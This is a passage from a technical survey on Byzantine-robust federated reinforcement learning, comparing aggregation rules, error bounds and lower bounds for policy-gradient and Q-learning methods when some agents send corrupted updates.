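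The trimmed mean takes little compute, but it counts as order-optimal only if Δ is treated as a constant. Even without the constants in λ, its corruption term is 0.09 × 280, or about 25 times the lone agent's count. For a policy with more than about 30 parameters, the trimmed mean has a worse guarantee than Krum* and the geometric median, neither of which Ganesh and colleagues call order-optimal.

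Larger groups do not solve the problem if the attacker fraction stays the same, because Δ² is 4(N − f) for a large network, so f²Δ²/N² grows in proportion to N. Ganesh and colleagues claim linear speedup for up to about √N attackers. At that limit, with ten attackers among 100 agents, the expression is 0.02 without Δ but 3.6 with it. Linear speedup requires N to be at least about d·f², so a policy with 1,000 parameters would need about 1,000 agents to achieve it with a single attacker.

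These numbers can be used to rank the rules' guarantees but not their performance. In Ganesh and colleagues' CartPole tests with three attackers among ten agents, all six rules reached the maximum return.

### Whether newer rules remove the dimension factor

Much of the factor Δ comes from the analysis, not from the trimmed mean itself. *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) proves a κ for the trimmed mean that does not depend on the number of parameters. The criterion κ, described earlier, compares a rule's squared error with the average squared distance of the honest updates from their mean. That average is at most half the square of the honest spread, so λ² is at most κ/2. With 30 attackers among 100 agents, this lowers the bound on the trimmed mean's λ² from 51 to about 3.9.

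Using κ directly would also simplify the proof for Res-NHARPG. The proof would use the honest agents' average squared error instead of their largest error, so it would need neither the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality nor the factor log N. The sample count would be proportional to 1/N + κ. But Allouah and colleagues show that no rule can have κ below f/(N − 2f), so the corruption term would be of order f/N instead of f²/N². In the example, ignoring constants, the total would be 0.31 instead of 0.10.

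Nearest-neighbour mixing, the pre-processing step mentioned earlier, comes from the same paper and can close the remaining gap. It replaces each update with the average of the N − f updates nearest to it, including itself. Allouah and colleagues prove only a bound on κ, of order f/N, but a bound on λ also follows from the definition of mixing.

Let D be the honest spread. An honest agent has N − f honest updates within distance D, counting its own, so the N − f updates closest to it all lie within D as well. This group differs from the honest set by at most f replacements, each of which changes the sum by at most 2D. Every mixed honest update therefore lies within 2fD/(N − f) of the honest mean. If N − f of N points lie within a distance r of some point, their geometric median lies within r(N − f)/√(N(N − 2f)) of it. Mixing followed by the geometric median thus has

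λ ≤ 2f/√(N(N − 2f))

Δ does not appear, and λ is of order f/N as long as the attacker fraction stays clearly below one half. With 30 attackers among 100 agents, λ² is 0.90, close to the 0.73 of minimum-diameter averaging. The server has to compare only 4,950 pairs of updates instead of 3 × 10²⁵ groups.

With five attackers among 100 agents, λ² is about 0.011. The total, including the log N factor, is then 0.06, a sixteenfold reduction relative to a lone agent if the theorem's other constants are ignored. The trimmed mean's published λ² is 1.05 in the same case, which gives no reduction.

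Allouah and colleagues also tested mixing on classifying handwritten digits. Four of the 17 agents were attackers, and the data differed greatly between agents. Mixing raised the worst accuracy across five attacks from 27 to 79 per cent with the trimmed mean and from 58 to 75 per cent with the geometric median. The Res-NHARPG theorem does not cover image classifiers. For reinforcement learning, mixing removes Δ from the guarantee but not the Fisher condition, so the theorem still does not cover the large networks for which Δ matters most.

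## What can be proved when agents learn a value function instead?

If a problem is small enough for the server to store one number for every state-action pair, the agents can learn the optimal value function Q*, and the proofs need no Fisher condition. Maity and Mitra prove such a guarantee for Robust Async-Fed-Q, which the first section introduced.

### Why errors do not build up

The Bellman operator 𝒯 turns one table of values into another:

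(𝒯Q)(s, a) = E[r(s, a)] + γ · E[max Q(s′, a′) over all a′]

Q* is the only table that an exact Bellman update leaves unchanged. If two tables differ by at most D in every entry, their best next values also differ by at most D, and discounting reduces this bound to γD. Each exact update therefore multiplies the largest error by at most γ.

Attackers and noise cause the server to compute 𝒯Q with an error of at most u. If the server replaces the whole table each round, the table's new error is at most γ times the old one plus u, so in the long run the error cannot stay above u/(1−γ). For γ = 0.9, this limit is 10u. In the repeated two-action problem, the table ranks the actions correctly when its error is below 0.5, so attackers cannot change the final policy if they shift each round's result by less than 0.05. If they distort the table once and then stop, the distortion falls below 1 per cent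 of its original size after 44 rounds.

In Maity and Mitra's setting, each honest agent collects data with a fixed behaviour policy that tries every action in every state, so the theorem assumes adequate exploration. The server's table affects only how agents process their data, so a successful attack cannot change which data they collect. With policy gradient methods, a successful attack also changes the data that honest agents collect.

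### One update per epoch

Training consists of T rounds, called epochs, and each agent collects M/T of its M samples in each epoch. During an epoch, each honest agent keeps the server's table Q fixed and sends the average of its Bellman samples for every state-action pair (s, a). Each sample is a reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, and its mean is (𝒯Q)(s, a).

For each pair, the server randomly splits the agents' averages into two halves. It uses the first half to set a lower and an upper limit, moves any value in the second half outside these limits to the nearer limit, and averages the second half. It then moves the pair's entry of Q a fraction η of the way towards this average.

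Most federated Q-learning methods instead let each agent update its own table many times between messages. Maity and Mitra argue that the extra noise from these local updates helps attackers hide. Suppose one action repeats forever and gives a reward of 0 or 2 with equal probability, so its value is 10 when the discount factor γ is 0.9. The server takes the trimmed mean of the messages from 90 honest agents and 10 attackers.

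If each agent sends one Bellman sample per round, about 45 honest agents report a reward of 2, while about 45 others and the attackers report 0. After the server drops the ten highest and ten lowest values, the average reward is 0.875 instead of 1, and the table settles around 8.75 however long training continues. This is the same kind of permanent error that Karimireddy and colleagues found for rules without memory.

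If each agent averages 10,000 samples while its table stays fixed, the honest agents' averages have a standard deviation of 0.01. The attackers can then shift the trimmed mean by about 0.002, and the table settles within about 0.02 of the true value.

Using the same 10,000 samples for local updates with a step size of 0.1 is much less effective. Each agent's table mostly reflects its last few hundred samples, so the honest tables have a standard deviation of about 0.7. The attackers can shift the result by about 0.15. Longer epochs do not reduce this shift. A smaller step size would, but the agents would learn more slowly.

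Robust Async-Fed-Q also uses a rule without memory. It avoids the permanent error because T grows only with the logarithm of N·M, so almost all additional data goes into longer epochs. Because honest agents also store nothing from one epoch to the next, the proof would still work if the attackers changed from epoch to epoch, provided that the choice of attackers did not depend on that epoch's data.

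### The error bound

Let m again be the probability with which an agent visits its rarest state-action pair, and let R be the largest possible reward. Theorem 1 first assumes that the visited states are independent draws from each agent's long-run distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ, the largest error in the final table is then at most of order

R/(1−γ)^(5/2) · [1/√(m·N·M) + α/√(m·M)]

This leaves out logarithms and a negligible term for the starting error. With 100 agents and α = 0.1, the two terms are equal and sum to 0.2/√(m·M), compared with 1/√(m·M) for a single agent. The error is therefore about one fifth as large, as it would be with 25 honest agents.

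Maity and Mitra also prove a nearly matching lower bound and extend the theorem to agents that each see only part of the state space.

The proof has three steps. First, with high probability, every honest agent visits every pair at least ¾·m·M/T times in every epoch. Second, given these visit counts and the server's table, an honest message is an average of independent Bellman samples, each at most R/(1−γ) in size. Its noise therefore shrinks as 1/√(m·M/T), and a theorem about the server's clipping rule bounds the error u in every epoch. Third, the contraction limits the total error to u/(1−γ) plus what remains of the starting error.

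The power of 1−γ also follows from these steps. The magnitude of the samples and the accumulation over epochs each contribute a factor of 1/(1−γ). Dividing the data among T epochs contributes the remaining factor of 1/√(1−γ), since T is proportional to 1/(1−γ).

The number of table entries appears in the guarantee only inside a logarithm, unlike the dimension factor in the trimmed mean's guarantee for policy gradients. A table's error is the largest error in any single entry, so small errors in many entries do not add up within a round.

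### What the theorem requires

The theorem sets minimum values for N and M. Suppose γ = 0.9, δ = 0.05, and agents visit 100 state-action pairs equally often. If the unspecified constant in the number of epochs is about 1, the theorem's conditions require 57 agents, 221 epochs and 6.9 × 10⁷ samples per agent. Each agent then visits every pair about 3,100 times per epoch.

The server's rule needs far more agents than this. It picks its lower and upper limits by rank, using the number

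ζ = 8α + 24·ln(4/δ₁)/N

where δ₁ is the accepted probability of failure for a single entry in a single epoch. The lower limit is below the upper one only if ζ is less than about one half. This requires α < 1/16, although Maity and Mitra state the theorem for any α below one half. In the example, it also requires more than 1,300 agents if there are no attackers and about 6,700 if 5 per cent are attackers. The case of 100 agents with ten attackers therefore illustrates the rate, but the theorem does not cover it.

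If α = 0.1 and the federation is very large, the two limits cross. The rule as printed then returns a value near the 20th percentile of the agents' averages, which is too low by roughly one standard deviation of the honest agents' averages. Adding more agents does not reduce this error.

The bound can be too loose to be useful even when the conditions are met. With 1,343 agents, no attackers, R = 1 and the minimum amount of data, the error bound is at least 0.98, while the true values are at most 10. Guaranteeing an error below 0.5 would take about four times as much data.

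The number of samples required grows in proportion to 1/m, so rarely visited states increase it. If agents in the first section's chain of 20 correct choices act at random and start again after each mistake, they take the last correct action about once in two million steps. The theorem then requires about three trillion samples per agent.

### Learning from one continuous trajectory

Consecutive states in a real trajectory depend on each other, so Theorem 4 covers a version in which honest agents use only every τ-th transition. The gap τ is about log₂(2NM/δ) times the mixing time, which is the number of steps after which an agent's starting point has little influence on where it is. The retained transitions are then indistinguishable from independent ones with probability at least 1 − δ/2, and the earlier bound holds with M/τ in place of M. If the mixing time is four steps, the example with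 100 pairs requires roughly 20 billion transitions per agent.

Maity and Mitra tested this on a ring of six states with a mixing time of four, using 1,600 agents, four of them attackers. The theorem prescribes a gap of τ = 140. When every version used 2,880 transitions per agent, the error was 0.044 without gaps, 0.037 with τ = 140 and 0.036 with independent samples.

However, each agent must collect 140 transitions for each one it uses. When each agent could collect only 8,400 transitions, using all of them gave an error of 0.022. Setting τ = 140 left only 60 transitions and gave an error of 4.98, more than 200 times larger. The gaps make the proof possible, but the algorithm worked much better without them in this experiment.

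### Simulations with independent attackers and honest noise

The main simulations use a grid world with 100 states, 50 actions and γ = 0.7. Plain averaging failed even with only two attackers among 2,000 agents. The robust rule stayed stable with five attackers among 2,000 agents, under all four attacks that Maity and Mitra compared. Two of these attacks send values with a magnitude of one million, one reverses and enlarges the honest average, and one sends values one standard deviation from that average. Increasing the epoch length from 500 to 64,000 samples reduced the error about tenfold, close to the factor of 11 that the theorem predicts.

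For a fixed amount of data, the error fell as the number of epochs increased to about 40, then rose because each epoch had too few samples.

Four standard test problems from the Gymnasium library gave these errors:

| Problem | 1,600 → 4,800 agents, α = 0.0025 | α = 0 → 0.01, 3,200 agents |
|---|---|---|
| CliffWalking | 0.26 → 0.13 | 0.19 → 0.25 |
| FrozenLake | 0.21 → 0.10 | 0.11 → 0.18 |
| Taxi | 0.30 → 0.22 | 0.23 → 0.31 |
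| Blackjack | 0.19 → 0.16 | 0.15 → 0.17 |

The theorem predicts that tripling the number of agents divides the sampling term by 1.7. The error fell by about that factor or slightly more in the first two problems, and by less in the others. The Taxi results are inconsistent, since a separate sweep with 1,600 agents gives an error of 0.51 without attackers.

These tests provide little evidence about the corruption term, because the theorem implies that it is only about α√N times the size of the sampling term. That ratio is at most 0.7 in the table's settings and 0.11 in the comparison of the four attacks. Agents in the Gymnasium tests also received one independent sample for every pair in each epoch, so they did not have to explore or average large batches.

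One grid-world experiment goes up to α = 0.2, where the corruption term should dominate, but its attackers add 10,000 to every message and are easy to detect. The printed value of ζ exceeds 1 at this attacker fraction, so those runs must have set the server's limits another way.

### When agents also have to explore

In *Byzantine-Robust Online and Offline Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove a regret bound for agents that choose their actions with the policy they are learning. Regret is the total reward that honest agents lose during training compared with following the best policy from the start. Each agent plays K episodes of H steps, and rewards lie between 0 and 1.

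Because agents explore, some have much more data about a given pair than others. Chen and colleagues' estimator, Weighted-Clique, takes each agent's average and its number of samples:

1. It cuts the 2f largest sample counts down to the next largest, so attackers gain nothing by claiming a million samples.
2. It draws an interval around each average, wide enough that all honest intervals contain the true mean with high probability. More samples give a narrower interval.
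3. It finds the largest group of intervals that share a common point.
4. It averages that group, weighting each agent by its reduced sample count.

The honest agents' intervals all contain the true mean, so the largest group of overlapping intervals has at least N − f members, most of them honest. An attacker in the group must have an interval that overlaps the honest agents' intervals, which limits how far its average can be from the true mean. If every agent has n samples with standard deviation σ, the error is of order (σ/√n)·(1/√N + α√(log N)).

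The intervals have to be wide. Suppose seven honest agents each average 100 samples with a standard deviation of 1, and their averages are evenly spaced from −0.15 to 0.15. For δ = 0.05, each interval extends 0.35 on either side of the agent's average. If three attackers report 0.5, they remain in the group and move the result to 0.15, whereas the trimmed mean would return 0.075.

The proven bound also has large constants. For 100 agents and δ = 0.05, it improves on the standard single-agent bound only if fewer than 7 per cent of the agents are attackers.

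Weighted-Clique could replace the clipping rule in Robust Async-Fed-Q, because the Bellman samples are independent once the server fixes the Q-table. The agents would also have to send their visit counts, and the server would have to keep the result within the possible range of values. If the agents visited state-action pairs at similar rates, the theorem would extend to 100 agents with ten attackers, with the same dependence on N, α and M up to logarithmic factors.

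In the online algorithm, Byzan-UCBVI, all honest agents follow the same policy. An agent requests an update when its visit count for any state-action pair at any step has doubled. The server then works backwards from the last step of the episode. At each step, it sends the agents its value estimates for the next step, combines their averages with Weighted-Clique, and adds the estimator's error bound as a bonus. The bonus is large for pairs with little data, which encourages agents to try them.

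Attackers could keep asking for updates, so the server stops responding to an agent after about |S|·|A|·H·log₂K requests, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. With 100 agents, ten states, two actions, ten steps and a million episodes, there are at most 380,000 updates. Robust Async-Fed-Q needed 221 epochs in the earlier example, but that was for a different learning problem.

The total regret of the honest agents is at most of order

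(1 + α√N) · H² · |S| · √(|A|·N·K)

again without logarithms. Dividing by N·K gives an average loss per agent and episode proportional to 1/√(N·K) + α/√K, the same dependence on agents, attackers and data as in Maity and Mitra's theorem. With 100 agents, ten of them attackers, the average loss is again a fifth of a lone agent's.

The theorem requires α to be at most (1 − 1/N)/3 because Weighted-Clique needs data from at least 2f + 1 agents. The attackers may claim to have no data, so at least 2f + 1 of the N agents must be honest.

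The regret that Chen and colleagues call near-optimal is near-optimal only in its dependence on N, K and |A|. *Regret-Optimal Q-Learning with Low Cost for Single-Agent and Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zheng and Xue, 2025) gives a lower bound for training without attackers that is smaller by a factor of √(H·|S|), or about 32 for ten steps and 100 states.

Part of the difference arises because Byzan-UCBVI reuses all past data at every update. Its value estimates therefore depend on the same data that the server averages, so the proof has to cover every value function the server might have computed, which adds a factor of √|S|. Maity and Mitra avoid this factor by using fresh data in each epoch.

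Even without attackers, an algorithm can need a large amount of data before its guarantee becomes near-optimal. Zhang and colleagues designed their algorithm to keep this requirement low, but it still needs a number of steps of order N·|S|·|A|·H¹⁰, where the factor H¹⁰ is ten billion for ten-step episodes.

### Learning from existing records

Chen and colleagues' second algorithm, Byzan-PEVI, learns from data the agents have already collected, such as hospital records. It subtracts the error bound instead of adding it, so the policy avoids actions with little data. The theorem compares the learned policy with any chosen policy, optimal or not.

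One part of the bound shrinks as honest agents contribute more data. The second part depends on how often the comparison policy uses a state-action pair that fewer than 2f + 1 honest agents have recorded, where f is the number of attackers. With ten attackers among 100 agents, the threshold is 21 honest agents. The second part equals 2H times the expected number of such uses per episode, where H is the number of steps in an episode. If episodes last ten steps and the policy uses such a pair once every 100 episodes, the second part is 0.2.

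Uneven data also weakens the bound. Suppose one of 90 honest agents has 1,000 samples of a pair and the others have one each. The bound is about the same as if all 90 had one sample, because the server cannot verify that the agent with the most data is honest.

### Which result was first

Maity and Mitra describe their theorem as the first in federated reinforcement learning to combine linear speedup with a corruption term that vanishes as data accumulates. Ganesh and colleagues' 2024 theorem for Res-NHARPG already has both properties, apart from a fixed error that depends on the policy class. But its Fisher condition excludes tabular softmax policies, so it does not give the same guarantee for finite problems.

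Chen and colleagues' regret bound is a stronger objection because it covers finite problems, has the same two terms, and was published four years earlier. The broad claim therefore does not hold. Maity and Mitra also claim the first such result for robust federated Q-learning, and neither earlier theorem contradicts this narrower claim. They also extend Chen and colleagues' setting by proving a guarantee for one continuous trajectory, without resets between episodes.

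### Fixed policies and function approximation

Temporal-difference learning estimates the value of a fixed policy instead of the best one. Maity and Mitra say that earlier work on robust multi-agent versions proves convergence only in the limit, without a rate. Their proof would give a rate for a server that stores a full table if the agents replaced the largest next entry with the average of the next entries under the fixed policy. The proof would still hold because the corresponding Bellman operator also contracts by a factor of γ, and no other step depends on taking the maximum.

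Larger problems require function approximation, in which a limited number of parameters determines all the values. The contraction can then fail even without attackers or noise. Suppose state 1 leads to state 2, state 2 leads back to itself, and all rewards are zero. A single parameter w represents the two values as w and 2w. For γ = 0.9 and w = 1, the Bellman operator gives both states a value of 1.8. The least-squares fit to these values is w = 1.08, so the error grows by 8 per cent per round, or about 2,200-fold over 100 rounds. Any error that attackers introduce grows in the same way.

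The result depends on which states the data come from. If all the samples come from state 2, where the agent spends its time in the long run, the fit is w = 0.9 and the error shrinks. More generally, for a fixed policy and values that are linear in the parameters, weighting states by how often the policy visits them restores the contraction. A robust version would still have to combine whole parameter vectors, and doing so with the coordinate-wise trimmed mean would bring back the dimension factor in that method's guarantee.

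Maity and Mitra leave function approximation to future work, as do Chen and colleagues. Chen and colleagues cite a regret bound by Jadbabaie, Li and colleagues (2022) for linear bandits, which are one-step problems with rewards linear in known features. The bound per agent and round is of order 1/√K + (α/K)^(1/4). It holds even if different agents are attackers in each round, but it does not improve as more agents join, and halving its corruption term takes 16 times as many rounds.

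## Which losses can no defence remove?

If all agents face the same environment, attackers increase the amount of data any algorithm needs, but enough data still brings the error to zero. If the environments differ, some error can remain no matter how much data the agents collect.

### The cost of attackers in a shared environment

Ganesh and colleagues compare their algorithm with a lower bound that Alistarh and colleagues proved for distributed training under attack. The task is to minimise a straight line over the interval from −D to D. The slope is either ε/D or −ε/D, so any point within ε of the minimum lies on the correct side of zero, and the algorithm has to find out which way the line slopes. Each agent has M noisy estimates of the slope, each within V of the true value. No algorithm succeeds with probability 2/3 unless M is at least of order

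(D²V²/ε²) · (1/N + f²/N²)

ignoring logarithms.

Suppose D and V are both 1 and ε is 0.01. The average over N agents has a standard deviation of up to 1/√(N·M), and attackers can hide a shift of about α/√M. A slope of 0.01 can be distinguished from both only if M is at least about 10,000/N and at least about 10,000α². If a tenth of the agents are attackers, each agent needs at least about 100 estimates, however many agents join.

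Even a few attackers limit how much a large federation can reduce the data each agent needs. Ignoring constants, 10,000 honest agents could each learn with one ten-thousandth of the data that a lone agent needs. If 100 of the 10,000 agents are attackers, the largest possible reduction falls from 10,000-fold to 5,000-fold, and with 1,000 attackers it falls to about 99-fold.

### Whether this bound applies to policy gradients

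Expected return is not linear, and Ganesh and colleagues acknowledge that their setting may not include the functions used in the lower bound. They expect the bound to hold anyway, because it holds for any class of functions that includes linear ones. They also note that a single agent needs on the order of 1/ε² trajectories even without attackers. N agents therefore each need at least on the order of 1/(N·ε²), which matches the order of the full bound when f is below √N.

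The argument about linear functions fails because rewards are bounded, so the return cannot be linear over all parameter values. A bigger problem is that the theorem's own assumptions imply that no policy's optimality gap exceeds the fixed error √ε_bias/(1−γ). Moving the parameters from any starting policy in the direction −∇J lowers the return, which cannot fall forever, so the gradient must come arbitrarily close to zero along the way. At such a point, the Fisher condition limits the optimality gap to about the fixed error. The starting policy is at least as good, so its gap is no larger.

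Under these assumptions, every policy meets the target of "fixed error plus ε" before training begins, so no lower bound on the data needed can hold. For a lower bound to hold, the assumptions would have to apply only to a limited region of parameters, like the interval in Alistarh and colleagues' problem.

The cost of attackers is still real in reinforcement learning, but it takes a different argument to prove it.

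### Two problems that the server cannot tell apart

Maity and Mitra prove a lower bound using a decision process with one state and one action. The reward is Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, so the only value to learn is Q* = μ/(1−γ). Each agent sends the server all M of its reward samples, which gives the server more information than it would have in federated learning. Each agent is independently an attacker with probability α.

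The proof compares two worlds with slightly different mean rewards. Let p₁ be the probability density of an honest agent's whole record in the world with the lower mean, and p₂ the density in the other world. Attackers in the lower world send only records that are more likely under p₂, drawing them with density

((1 − α)/α) · (p₂ − p₁)

In the higher world, they do the reverse. In both worlds, the server receives each possible record with density (1 − α) times the larger of p₁ and p₂, so no algorithm on the server can distinguish the two worlds, however many agents take part.

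For the attackers' densities to add up to 1, the total variation distance between p₁ and p₂ (the largest difference in the probabilities they give to any event) must be α/(1 − α). The mean rewards can then differ by at least 2ασ/√M, so the two values of Q* differ by at least 2ασ/((1−γ)√M). Any estimate is therefore wrong by at least ασ/((1−γ)√M) in one of the two worlds.

For example, let σ = 1, γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, with 10,000 samples per agent. The two worlds can differ by about 0.0028 in mean reward and 0.028 in value, so in one of them the error is at least 0.014 with probability at least 1/2. (The published theorem gives a probability of 1/4 because its proof uses a more general inequality.) The average of a false record is typically only 1.25 standard deviations from the honest mean, so few of these records look unusual. Collecting 100 times as much data would reduce the unavoidable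 error tenfold.

This model differs slightly from the one in Maity and Mitra's upper bound because the number of attackers is random rather than capped at αN. With 100 agents and α = 0.1, more than ten are attackers about 42 per cent of the time. Making each agent an attacker with probability 0.05 instead reduces this to about 1 per cent, but also roughly halves the lower bound.

### Visit frequencies, transitions and exploration

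The single state-action pair in this construction appears in every sample, but in larger problems agents visit some pairs rarely. The main text of Maity and Mitra describes a lower bound that accounts for visit frequencies as ongoing work, but their appendix proves one. The proof adds a second, uninformative action, and the agents choose the informative one with probability m. Each agent then has only about m·M useful samples, so the unavoidable error is of order α/((1−γ)√(m·M)). If agents divide their time equally among 5,000 pairs, this error is about 71 times the error for a single pair.

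The upper and lower bounds now agree on α, m and M, but not on the discount factor γ. The upper bound contains 1/(1−γ)^(5/2) and the lower bound contains 1/(1−γ). These terms differ by a factor of 1,000 when γ = 0.99.

Part of the difference arises because the lower bound is for agents that already know the environment's transition probabilities. Suppose a state gives a reward of 1 per step, and the agent stays there with an unknown probability p near 0.99 and otherwise moves to a state that never gives any reward. The value of the first state is 1/(1−γp), or about 50. If each agent observes 10,000 transitions from it and a tenth of the agents are attackers, the attackers can make two values of p that differ by about 0.0003 indistinguishable. The state's value differs by about 0.7 between these two cases, so the error is at least 0.35 in one of them. With a known transition and an unknown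 reward of 0 or 1, the same argument gives a minimum error of only 0.07. The loss from unknown transitions grows as 1/(1−γ)^(3/2), which still leaves a factor of 1/(1−γ) between the bounds.

Maity and Mitra's agents also follow a fixed behaviour policy, but letting them explore does not remove the loss. Suppose action B gives a reward of 1 with probability one half, and action A gives a reward of 1 with probability slightly above one half in one world and slightly below it in the other. Suppose also that each agent has a list of the rewards it would receive from A, one for each of its M episodes. The attackers replace their lists with false ones, chosen as in the proof above, and otherwise follow the algorithm. The combined lists then have the same distribution in both worlds, so training produces each policy with the same probability in both. Those policies cannot favour the better action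 in both worlds, so the optimality gap is of order α/√M in at least one of them.

Each agent therefore needs on the order of α²/ε² episodes to reach a gap of ε. This is the term that attackers add to Alistarh and colleagues' bound, now proved for a small reinforcement learning problem and without any condition on how the policy depends on its parameters.

### When the environments differ

Honest agents in different environments may disagree even with perfect data.

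Suppose ten agents must share one policy for choosing between actions A and B. Seven of them report that A pays 0.3 and B pays nothing. The other three report that A pays nothing and B pays 1. If all ten are honest, the average reward is 0.21 for A and 0.30 for B, so B is the better choice. If the three are attackers, A pays 0.3 to every honest agent and B pays nothing.

The server receives the same messages in both cases. If it chooses A with probability p, it loses 0.09p in the first case and 0.3(1 − p) in the second. The worst-case loss is smallest at p ≈ 0.77, where the server loses about 0.07 in either case. More data would not help because the reports contain no noise.

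Theorists measure such differences by gradient dissimilarity. Let Jᵢ be the expected return in agent i's environment and J the average of these returns over the honest agents. The dissimilarity is bounded by ζ² if, for every θ,

average over honest agents of ‖∇Jᵢ(θ) − ∇J(θ)‖² ≤ ζ²

In the example with one parameter and p = 0.5, the gradient is 0.075 for seven of the agents and −0.25 for the other three. If all ten are honest, the average gradient is −0.0225 and the dissimilarity is about 0.022. If the three are attackers, the average gradient of the honest agents is 0.075, which has the opposite sign.

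Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) prove in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* that, for any algorithm, there are smooth, strongly convex losses with dissimilarity at most ζ² for which the expected squared gradient at the final parameters is at least of order αζ², where α is the fraction of agents that are attackers. Neither longer training nor more gradient estimates reduce this error, because the server cannot distinguish an honest agent with unusual data from an attacker.

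As in ByzPG's bound, the error is proportional to α rather than α² because a limit on an average squared difference allows a few very unusual values. Here, those values come from a few very unusual agents.

### Attackers who copy honest agents

Karimireddy and colleagues also introduce the mimic attack, which exploits these differences without sending anything unusual. Every attacker copies the updates of one honest agent, which gives that agent's data too much weight. The researchers tested the attack on classifying handwritten digits with 25 agents, five of them attackers, and gave the honest agents different digits. The table shows the accuracy with and without bucketing in pairs, the pre-processing step that averages random pairs of updates.

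| Rule | Without bucketing | With bucketing |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 93% | 93% |
| Krum | 37% | 53% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 64% | 79% |
| Geometric median | 79% | 91% |

Plain averaging is the most accurate here because copied updates can shift it only slightly, whereas the other rules may exclude whole groups of honest agents. When all agents had similar data, every rule reached at least 90 per cent accuracy under the same attack.

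Bucketing helped in this experiment, but Allouah and colleagues point out that it is not guaranteed to reduce the differences in every round, whatever the group size. The random groups may consist of similar agents. With two honest agents of each of two kinds, for example, random pairing matches agents of the same kind a third of the time, and the averages then differ as much as the original updates. Attackers who know the grouping can do the most damage in those rounds.

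Ignoring distant updates, as Wang and colleagues propose, does not solve the problem either. In one of their examples, two honest groups of equal size have gradients a distance G on either side of their mean. If one agent in five is an attacker and the attackers copy one group's gradient, the rule keeps every update and the result shifts by 0.2G.

### What this means for reinforcement learning

Karimireddy and colleagues prove their lower bound for strongly convex losses, so it does not directly apply to expected returns. But the example with actions A and B is a reinforcement learning problem, and it shows that no algorithm can avoid a permanent loss in general.

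Their upper bound carries over more easily. It covers any smooth objective, convex or not, as long as honest gradient estimates are unbiased and have bounded variance. Policy gradients meet these conditions under the assumptions on rewards and scores in the earlier sections. If agents send momentum and the server uses a suitable robust rule, the average squared gradient over T rounds is at most of order

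αζ² + σ·√((α + 1/N)/T) + 1/T

The last two terms vanish as training continues, leaving an error that matches the lower bound. Policy gradient methods are therefore guaranteed to converge under attack when agents' environments differ, but only to the neighbourhood of a stationary point.

That neighbourhood can include every policy. In the example, αζ² is about 0.0067 when the server allows for three attackers. If all ten agents are honest, the squared gradient of their average return never exceeds 0.0005, so every policy satisfies the bound. A bound on ζ from the general assumptions would be even less useful, because in the pole-balancing example with a maximum gradient length of 10,000, those assumptions guarantee only that ζ is at most 10,000.

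Small differences in transitions can make ζ large because they build up over an episode. Suppose two groups of robots need 100 steps to reach a reward. The first group always gets there, but robots in the second have a 1 per cent chance of breaking down at each step. Under the same policy, the second group reaches the reward 37 per cent as often. It also collects less data about the later states, so its gradient estimates there are noisier.

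The dissimilarity also depends on the policy. Two environments may be identical in every state the current policy visits but differ elsewhere. If attackers push the policy towards states where the environments differ, honest updates diverge further and malicious ones become harder to distinguish from them. The upper bound covers this only by requiring one value of ζ for every policy. A more precise theorem would have to relate ζ to the differences in rewards and transitions under the policies that training produces. Ganesh and colleagues leave agents with different environments to future work.

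### Policies that suit every environment

The permanent error disappears if honest agents disagree less and less as training approaches a solution. Karimireddy and colleagues prove this when the agents' dissimilarity is at most B²‖∇J‖², where B² is below 1/(60cα) and c is a constant of the aggregation rule. This bound requires every honest agent's gradient to be zero at any stationary point of the average return. They argue that large supervised models usually meet this requirement because one model can fit all the agents' data.

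In reinforcement learning, one policy would have to suit every environment. No policy can do this in the example with actions A and B unless the state shows which environment the agent is in. If it does, the policy can choose A in one environment and B in the other.

Even so, the condition on B may fail, for example when the policy has separate parameters for each environment and has already learned the first. Only agents in the second environment then still have a gradient. If they make up a share s of the honest agents, B² must be at least (1 − s)/s. With c = 1 and one attacker in 100, the theorem then requires s to be above 37.5 per cent. The constant 60 probably overstates the difficulty, but a robust rule can wrongly treat honest agents as attackers when only a small group of them has something left to learn.

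Another way to avoid the error is to give each agent its own model. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning* (Toso, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) studies supervised learning in which all agents share a representation of the data but each fits its own final layer. If such a model can describe every honest agent's data, differences between agents add no permanent term to the error bound. The final layers never pass through the server, so attackers cannot corrupt them directly, but each agent has to learn its layer from its own data. The proof does not cover reinforcement learning, where a change in the final layer would also change the states that an agent visits.

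### State-action pairs that few agents can reach

Agents in the same environment can also visit different parts of it. Maity and Mitra extend their algorithm to this case, known as partial coverage. For each state-action pair, they define a source set of the agents that visit the pair with positive probability in the long run. The server updates the pair's value using only the messages from that set.

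Even if attackers are a small minority of all agents, they can make up half or more of a source set, the agents that can reach a given state-action pair. Suppose ten of 100 agents are attackers, and all ten are among the 20 that can reach a certain pair. Ten of the 20 report a reward of 1 on every visit, and the other ten report 0. Either group could be the honest one. If the agent stays at this pair forever and γ = 0.9, the pair's value is either 10 or 0, so any estimate is wrong by at least 5 in one of the two cases. The error can also spread to pairs that lead there, and may still be as large as 1.7 ten steps earlier.

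Maity and Mitra make this argument only for a source set that consists entirely of attackers, but the example shows that half is enough. Their Theorem 3 accordingly limits the attackers separately for every pair:

number of attackers in the source set ≤ α · size of the source set, with α < 1/2

The previous section's error bound then holds if N is replaced by the size of the smallest source set and m is the lowest visit probability among agents that can reach a pair. If 1,000 agents take part but only 50 can reach some pair, the sampling term is about 4.5 times as large as it would be if all 1,000 could reach every pair.

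The server's clipping rule needed more than 1,300 agents in the previous section's example. It now needs that many agents that can reach each pair.

The server also has to know the source sets in advance. If it relied on the agents' own claims, every attacker could join every set. With ten attackers, a pair that eight honest agents can reach would then appear to have 18 visitors, most of them attackers. When the server knows the true sets, it can tolerate any ten attackers as long as at least 21 agents can reach each pair.

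Fewer agents per state-action pair may be enough if the attackers are scattered at random, but the risk adds up over many pairs. Suppose each agent has a 10 per cent chance of being an attacker and only three agents can reach each pair. Attackers then form a majority at 2.8 per cent of pairs on average, or about 140 in a problem with 5,000. With 21 agents per pair, the expected number of pairs with an attacker majority falls below 0.01.

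## Can the guarantee survive without a trusted server?

Agents can replace the server with messages among themselves and still provably reach a stationary point. DecByzPG, the decentralised version of ByzPG, does this if fewer than a quarter of the agents are Byzantine, whereas ByzPG tolerates up to half. DecByzPG's theorem also requires much more data than ByzPG's at high accuracy.

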